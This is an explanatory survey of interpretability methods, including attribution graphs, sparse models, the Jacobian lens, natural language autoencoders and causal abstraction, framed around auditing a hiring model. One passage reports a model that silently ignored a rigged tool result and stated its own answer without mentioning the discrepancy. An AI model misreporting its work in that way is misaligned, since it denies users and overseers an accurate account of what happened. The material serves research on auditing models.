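Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An assessor who receives one clear graph should ask how many other decisions the auditors tried to trace.

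Some failures come from the error terms, which have no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began in error terms. In another example, the model refused a prompt that used scrambled spelling and random capitals to ask for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders probably do worst on text unlike their training data, so CVs in unusual English may be harder to trace, just as they may be harder to probe.

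Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph also can't explain why a head attended to a particular position. It shows only what information moved from there. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows only that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier. The induction circuit from the Dursley example explains more because it includes the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

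The omission matters more when the model's task is mostly to choose where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the model's answer to the letter B beside the correct option, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. If a hiring model compares several applicants and names the best, a graph might likewise trace the name to that applicant's CV without showing why the model chose that applicant.

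The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can decide the outcome. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we have to notice that these features are off. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". An assessor could compare edited CVs in the same way, but would first need to guess which difference matters.

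Finally, the copy may not work like the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they ablated the first in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but many arrows could still be wrong. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonable one layer later but much worse after many layers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that in a safety audit the method could easily miss the computation that matters, so a graph without a suspicious path is weak evidence that the model has none.

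### Results from other groups

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for tracing models with openly available weights, so other researchers can now test the method. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays the graphs and lets users check them by changing features.

Goodfire wrote its own version of circuit tracing and tested it on a known mechanism in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model favours two-digit endings above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this in 2023 to neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that its transcoder reproduced the model's next token 59% of the time, in line with Anthropic's results. Goodfire also found features that respond to larger numbers in a sequence, including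 later dates in Roman numerals.

The mechanism only partly matched the earlier one. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found adjust to the year in the prompt. The most influential transcoder feature promoted large numbers regardless of the year, so it would support 62 as a continuation even when the prompt gave 1790. Another feature worked only for starting years from 6 to 14. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt about 1711, while Hanna and colleagues averaged over many prompts. The replication supports the claim that the method finds relevant features, but gives less support to the claim that it recovers how the model divides up the computation.

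Neuronpedia published a broader set of replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Because Anthropic took part, these are not fully independent. The most capable model in the tracing studies described here is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight commercial model. Much more capable models are now in use, and an assessor can't assume that the method works as well on them.

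### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Attribution graphs describe activations, and their features depend on how the transcoder was trained. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. It tries to write the model's weights as a sum of simple components, so that only a few components matter for any one input. A small table of weights can illustrate the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

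For the input (1, 1), the full table gives (2, 2). The first component alone also gives (2, 2), and the second gives (0, 0), so deleting the second would not change this output. For the input (1, −1), only the second component affects the output. Every number in the original table combines both components, so inspecting the weights one at a time could not reveal them.

Splitting a model's weights into components has advantages for an audit. If the components add up to the original weights, there is no error term, and the method can cover attention as well as neurons, since both consist of weights. It also leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce the model's abilities. But finding the components requires a separate training process, which may produce a simple division that does not reflect how the model works.

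Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the method in January 2025 and tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Goodfire has since published work on scaling it up and, in May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq and colleagues. Researchers don't yet know whether the method can fully explain ordinary language models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which appeared two months after the Goodfire paper, describes an interpretable set of weight components for such models as not yet identified.

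### Training models with few connections

Developers could also train a model from the start to be easy to trace. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to nearly every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained non-zero.

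They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task to a fixed standard. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while ablating only the circuit severely damaged it.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has just 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

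Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar procedure, although no one had traced it in those models.

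These explanations are unusually complete, but the researchers chose three simple-looking circuits to interpret by hand, and each took about a day. Circuits for harder tasks still contained neurons with several roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial share of the individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, a far larger share than in a dense model.

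Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, whereas Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model by current standards, has about 7 billion weights. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones, so an employer who insisted on a fully traceable hiring model would get a model that was much worse at assessing CVs.

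Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. They suggest building bridged models for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because explaining a leading model in full would take too many resources. So far they have shown the technique on two code-completion tasks in a dense model with four layers, and the effect on the second task was weaker.

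## Translating internal states into words

The methods described so far produce a probe score, a list of features or a graph, which someone then has to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two methods that produce words instead. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few short paragraphs. An assessor could run either one on the hiring model as it reads a CV and understand the result without training in interpretability. But a readable description can still be false, like the model's account of how it added 36 and 59.

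### How the Jacobian lens produces a list of words

The Jacobian lens improves on an older method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring table to activations from earlier layers. The logit lens works fairly well near the end of the model but often gives nonsense further back, because the same direction can mean different things in different layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how a change in an earlier layer affects the last one (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

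Suppose we change one number in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

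$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

In any single prompt, an activation may affect the output in ways peculiar to that prompt. Averaging removes most of these and leaves the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, rescales the result and applies the model's final table $W_U$:

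$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

For example, suppose activations have two numbers, and the final table uses the first as the score for "chair" and the second as the score for "spider". The logit lens would read the activation (2, 0) as "chair". But if

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad J_\ell h_\ell = (0.4,\ 1.8),$$

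and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first (ignoring the rescaling). An activation at this layer that starts out looking like "chair" usually ends up promoting "spider".

The method also gives every vocabulary item a direction at each layer, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. In the example, the direction for "spider" is (0.9, 0.1). An assessor could use such a direction as a probe without collecting labelled CVs, and reading an activation takes only one extra multiplication per layer.

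### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If $V$ is a table whose two columns are the directions for these words, the swap is

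$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ contains the strengths of the two directions, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If "spider" has strength 3 and "ant" 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, and everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model answered 6.

This resembles the swap of Texas for California in the previous section, but needs no transcoder. On 50 prompts that need one unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

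Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the animal swap had worked because the "ant" direction already contains some of the answer "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In calculations, too, intermediate results appear before the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranks 21 first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only near the end.

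The results were weaker when the researchers tested whether one swap works for many questions. Swapping France for China changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were weak in the lens before the swap, so a failed swap is poor evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

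### A small share of each concept

The lens captures only a small part of what a model represents. To measure that part, Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each result as closely as they could with 16 lens directions, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of its variance.

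That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the captured part with that of another sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they instead replaced the other 93% or so, rescaled to the same size, the new sport was among the top five in only 5% of trials.

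On other tasks, the model used information that the lens directions didn't carry, or didn't rely on the directions when they did. In one experiment, researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width, although numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked how long the line was.

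When scoring CVs, the model might mark down career gaps in the same way that it breaks lines. The lens might then show nothing about gaps during scoring, but show "gap" clearly once a recruiter asks about them. An assessor should therefore read the lens during ordinary scoring, and treat a readout that doesn't mention gaps as weak evidence that the model ignores them. Gurnee and colleagues give a similar warning about harmful behaviour that training has made automatic.

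### The workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues use these results to argue that combinations of a few lens directions, which they call the J-space, play a role in language models similar to that of the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The contents of the J-space can appear in the model's reports, change in response to instructions, carry intermediate steps and serve many different operations, while routine processing goes on without them.

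Experiments that removed the ten most active lens directions at each position support this division. Even when the researchers removed them across a wide range of layers, the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

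In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, accept many of the parallels but have several reservations. They ask for clearer evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. They also point out that a capacity of about 25 concepts seems high compared with the three or four items that people usually hold in working memory. On their account, the brain's workspace has dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The brain's workspace also relies on self-sustaining loops of activity, which a transformer largely lacks.

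Anthropic added experiments after their first draft that partly answer the first two points. When researchers blended the embeddings of two countries, early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model the activation settled near one country or the other. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at a time, with one or two in any single layer. The 25 directions therefore often describe the same few ideas. Dehaene and Naccache think it is still unclear whether these limits resemble human ones, and suggest that successive layers, and the model's rereading of its own output, may partly make up for the missing loops.

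An assessor doesn't need to settle this comparison with the brain. The swaps and removals are evidence about the model whether or not "workspace" is the right name, but they still don't cover routine uses of information.

### What a list of single words leaves out

The lens has directions only for single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as the separate entries "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. A concept with no short name may appear as loosely related words or not at all. In hiring, "returning to work after caring for a relative" could be one. Gurnee and colleagues extend the lens to longer phrases but expect that others can improve their method.

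The list also doesn't show how its entries are related. If the lens gives "mother", "gap" and "risk" at the end of a CV, the model may have judged the applicant a risk because she is a mother. Or it may have separately represented that she is a mother, has a gap in her insurance experience and has worked on risk assessment. Some readouts make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

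### Training two models to describe an activation

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences rather than single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build it from two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes a description of the activation. The activation reconstructor tries to recover the activation from this description alone. The pair works like a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of features.

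Training minimises the average squared error of the reconstruction,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\Big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2},$$

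where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations have a mean squared distance of 0.5 from their average and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Plain copies of the model can't do this at first. The verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both models some initial training, called a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a model predicting the next word must be "thinking about". The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

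Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers the activation more accurately from its description, which makes similar descriptions more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the descriptions by ordinary training. A penalty helps keep the verbalizer's descriptions readable.

A description can yield a low reconstruction error without being true or even legible. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE rose.

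The method also takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so an assessor could describe every token of a CV, but this becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, such as a year of hiring decisions.

### Planning a rhyme

In the first test case, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it begins this second line. The autoencoder's description of Opus 4.6's internal state at the line break also repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

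To test whether this plan affected the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results as a steering direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

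With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

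Steering a model towards text that contains "mouse" might make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model had no plan. A rhyme experiment with the Jacobian lens is better evidence of planning. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, the line ended with "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed to fit the new ending, as one would expect if the model had chosen the rhyme first.

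### A reply in Russian and an ignored tool

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that mentioned vodka got an answer in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each switching to a different language, the descriptions named that language long before the reply and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

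The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker whose "real" language it should use. The researchers guessed that some training examples had paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples. This is good evidence for the descriptions because they led to a prediction about the training data that anyone with access could check. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused it to switch languages.

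In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer afterwards. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

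An attribution graph supported most of this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The graph confirms the early calculation but provides less evidence about whether the model intended to deceive. A hiring model could likewise ignore a tool that had correctly counted an applicant's years of experience, and the recruiter would see only a plausible number.

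Anthropic has also used both methods to audit its models for hidden aims, and has used the lens to study the effects of training on ethical reflections.

### How often the descriptions are true

The autoencoders recover some information that researchers know to be present. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training progressed, and they could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one set of classification tasks.

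The descriptions also contain many confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and compare each claim with the text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or works, and 24% of claims about specific details. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were likewise related to the text. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

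These percentages cover only claims about the text, which a reader can check without an autoencoder. An assessor is more interested in claims about the model's processing, such as "the model suspects that this applicant has children", and nobody has comparable figures for those. Claims about processing could be more or less accurate than claims about the text.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

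An independent experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B shows that an accurate reconstruction does not require a true description, so the training process does not ensure that descriptions are true. The experimenters used Anthropic's published code with a smaller collection of texts, and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

Researchers first had Claude add a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every description. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of its 780 steps, probably because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. The researchers then told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false. Claude Opus 4.8 rated how plausible the resulting autoencoder's claims were, where "plausible" means true of the text.

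| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, the version that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary version's claims less truthful while its reconstructions improved.

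One likely reason is that a few true words provide most of the information needed for reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when it was supposed to write falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

The two models may also share a consistent code. Suppose the verbalizer describes every text about accounting as "a text about baking", and the reconstructor has learned to turn that phrase into a typical accounting activation. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and these changes reduced the FVE only slightly. But that test would miss the baking example, because the reconstructor would probably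 turn "a passage about making bread" into an accounting activation too.

A high FVE therefore shows that a description carries information to the reconstructor, which may not read it as a person would. Comparing models also supports this. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE (0.61) than either Qwen version, yet far more of its claims were true.

The failure may be milder elsewhere, since nobody would deliberately use false descriptions in practice and Qwen 2.5 7B is a small, old model. The ordinary warm start also gave about ten times as many plausible claims as the false one. But that difference means the truth of the final descriptions depends heavily on Claude's original guesses, which it made from the texts, without seeing any activations.

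### Working rules for readers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and distrusting individual details. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true in their tests. They also check claims against the original text and use a different method to confirm anything important. Deleting a claim to see whether the reconstruction gets worse helps only a little, because deleting true claims worsened it more on average but the results for single claims were noisy.

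Suppose the description of the model's internal state at the end of Ana's CV reads "mother of two returning after a four-year break". The assessor can check the length of the break against the CV and should ignore "of two" unless the CV mentions two children. If motherhood appears in the descriptions of many nearby tokens, it is a reasonable lead, which the assessor could test by editing the CV.

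The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer more than the activation contains. If the activation represents only "woman" and "career gap", the verbalizer might add "mother" because it makes the same association that the assessor is looking for in the hiring model. It might do so at every token, so checking more tokens wouldn't expose the mistake. A probe for parenthood, trained on labelled CVs and tested on people with career gaps but no children, would be a better check.

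### Asking questions about an activation

An assessor with a specific suspicion may prefer to ask an activation oracle about it directly. Activation oracles are language models that researchers train, using examples with known answers, to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" For instance, researchers might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to predict that the assistant will mention quantum mechanics.

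The oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built from their verbalizers did better than oracles that hadn't first been trained to describe activations. A simpler method, first training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked about as well and used fewer resources. With either method, rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's test score by 10%. The oracles also confidently made things up. When the researchers asked one about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

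A question can also suggest its own answer. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether Opus 4.6 took the user for a Russian speaker, a "yes" could have been a guess prompted by the question. The autoencoder's references to Russian were stronger evidence because nobody had mentioned Russian to it. An assessor who asks an oracle "Does the model think this applicant has children?" should therefore ask the same question about CVs that give no hint of children, and count how often it still answers yes.

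## How unique and how complete an explanation has to be

Suppose two auditors examine why the hiring model gave Ana a 4. One concludes that the model inferred from her career gap that she has children. The other concludes that it lowers the score for any career gap. Each has found a circuit and an intervention that changed the score as expected. One of them may have made a mistake, or their tests may be unable to distinguish between the two explanations.

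### Swapping values in a small network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. It treats each step of the algorithm as a variable and assigns that variable to some part of the network. The description is correct if changing the part always affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output. The algorithm can leave out most of the network's detail. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks this simplification into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one.

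Researchers test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, then copy the activation of one part from the source run into the base run. This is activation patching with a prediction attached, because the algorithm specifies what the output should now be. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the prediction is right:

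$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(b)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $A$ is the algorithm, $N$ is the network, and $H$ is the part of the network assigned to the variable $V$. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the example of a tiny network that computes the logical operation AND. We can read it as a hiring rule that recommends an interview only if an applicant is qualified ($x_1 = 1$) and experienced ($x_2 = 1$). The network has two hidden units,

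$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and recommends an interview if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is above 0. Its decisions are right for all four kinds of applicant. For someone with both attributes the result is 0.05, and for everyone else it is −0.45 or lower.

The obvious explanation is that $h_1$ stands for "qualified", $h_2$ stands for "experienced", and the last step checks for both. We can test this with an experienced but unqualified applicant as the base and a qualified but inexperienced one as the source. After we copy $h_1$ from the source, the algorithm has both and predicts an interview, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and rejects the applicant. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, which makes 32 swaps. Six fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

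The swaps fail because each unit also carries a little information about the other attribute, and the network needs that extra amount to get above 0. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on a swapped run. The retrained network has an IIA of 100% and makes the same four decisions as before. No behavioural test could distinguish it from the original, although the simple explanation is exactly right only for the retrained network.

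A low score can also mean that the researchers divided the network wrongly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built another AND network whose weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so that each hidden unit mixes both. Swapping single units gives wrong predictions, but every prediction is right if the activations are rotated back by 20 degrees before each swap. In larger networks, a training procedure can search for the best rotation.

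Even a perfect score can leave the meaning of a variable in doubt. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found a representation that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that it consisted of separate representations of the two words, and that the model had not yet computed the relation between them.

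### Thousands of perfect explanations

If only one explanation could reach a perfect score, an assessor could simply look for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one can, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

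Starting from the network, the researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they found an average of about 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with its activations. Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of computing XOR and searched for places in the network that could correspond to each. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. In total, more than 45,000 explanations met the usual standards, and most contradicted one another.

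As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow them down to one.

Results from such small networks may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so many procedures can give the same outputs for all of them. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop after four gates. A language model does far more tasks than that. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

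Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. The same reasoning applies to an assessor, whose question is usually narrower than "what is the algorithm?". If every explanation that passes the tests includes a step in which motherhood lowers Ana's score, the assessor doesn't have to choose among them. If only some include this step, the assessor again needs a case that distinguishes between them, such as a man's CV with the same gap.

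### When any algorithm fits any network

The rotations in Geiger and colleagues' search are a simple kind of mapping between activations and variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be simple, and a model may store some concepts in ways that a rotation can't separate. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore allowed mappings of any complexity and proved that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that the activations at each layer still identify the input exactly, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.

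Roughly, this works because the mapping can recover the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give the same output. With a mapping like this, both auditors could make their explanations of Ana's score fit perfectly, whatever the model had computed.

Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They used the task of choosing between Mary and John, with an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear. Their mapping was a neural network trained to make the swaps succeed. It reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest Pythia model they tested, a flexible mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear mapping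 came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, so its score did reflect what the model had learned.

The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Still, the mappings for random models scored well on examples that Sutter and colleagues had held out from training, so testing on new examples is not enough. An assessor should also check how well the same kind of mapping does on an untrained model, much as random baselines help to judge sparse autoencoders.

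No such control removes the dilemma in the paper's title. A simple mapping may miss information that the model uses, while a complex one may itself perform the computation attributed to the model. Researchers have not agreed on how complex a mapping should be, and they never settled the same trade-off for probes.

### The same accuracy with different circuits

Two models that behave alike can also need different explanations, even when researchers apply the same method to both. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to read a sequence of six binary digits and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Each network had only six hidden units, so the researchers could test every set of them.

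For each set, they replaced the units' activations with those from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. In ten of the networks, the smallest set for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two units. In nineteen it had three, and in one it had four.

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, again using the task with Mary and John. The five differed from one another only in the random numbers used for training. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. In each model, they took the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Switching the answer more than 90% of the time took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models.

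These numbers depend on the threshold and on what the circuit has to do. At 95%, GPT-2 small needs four heads, and the other models need two or three. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 small, because their circuit had to produce the answer with every other head's output replaced by its average. Three heads are enough to redirect the answer while the rest of the model runs normally.

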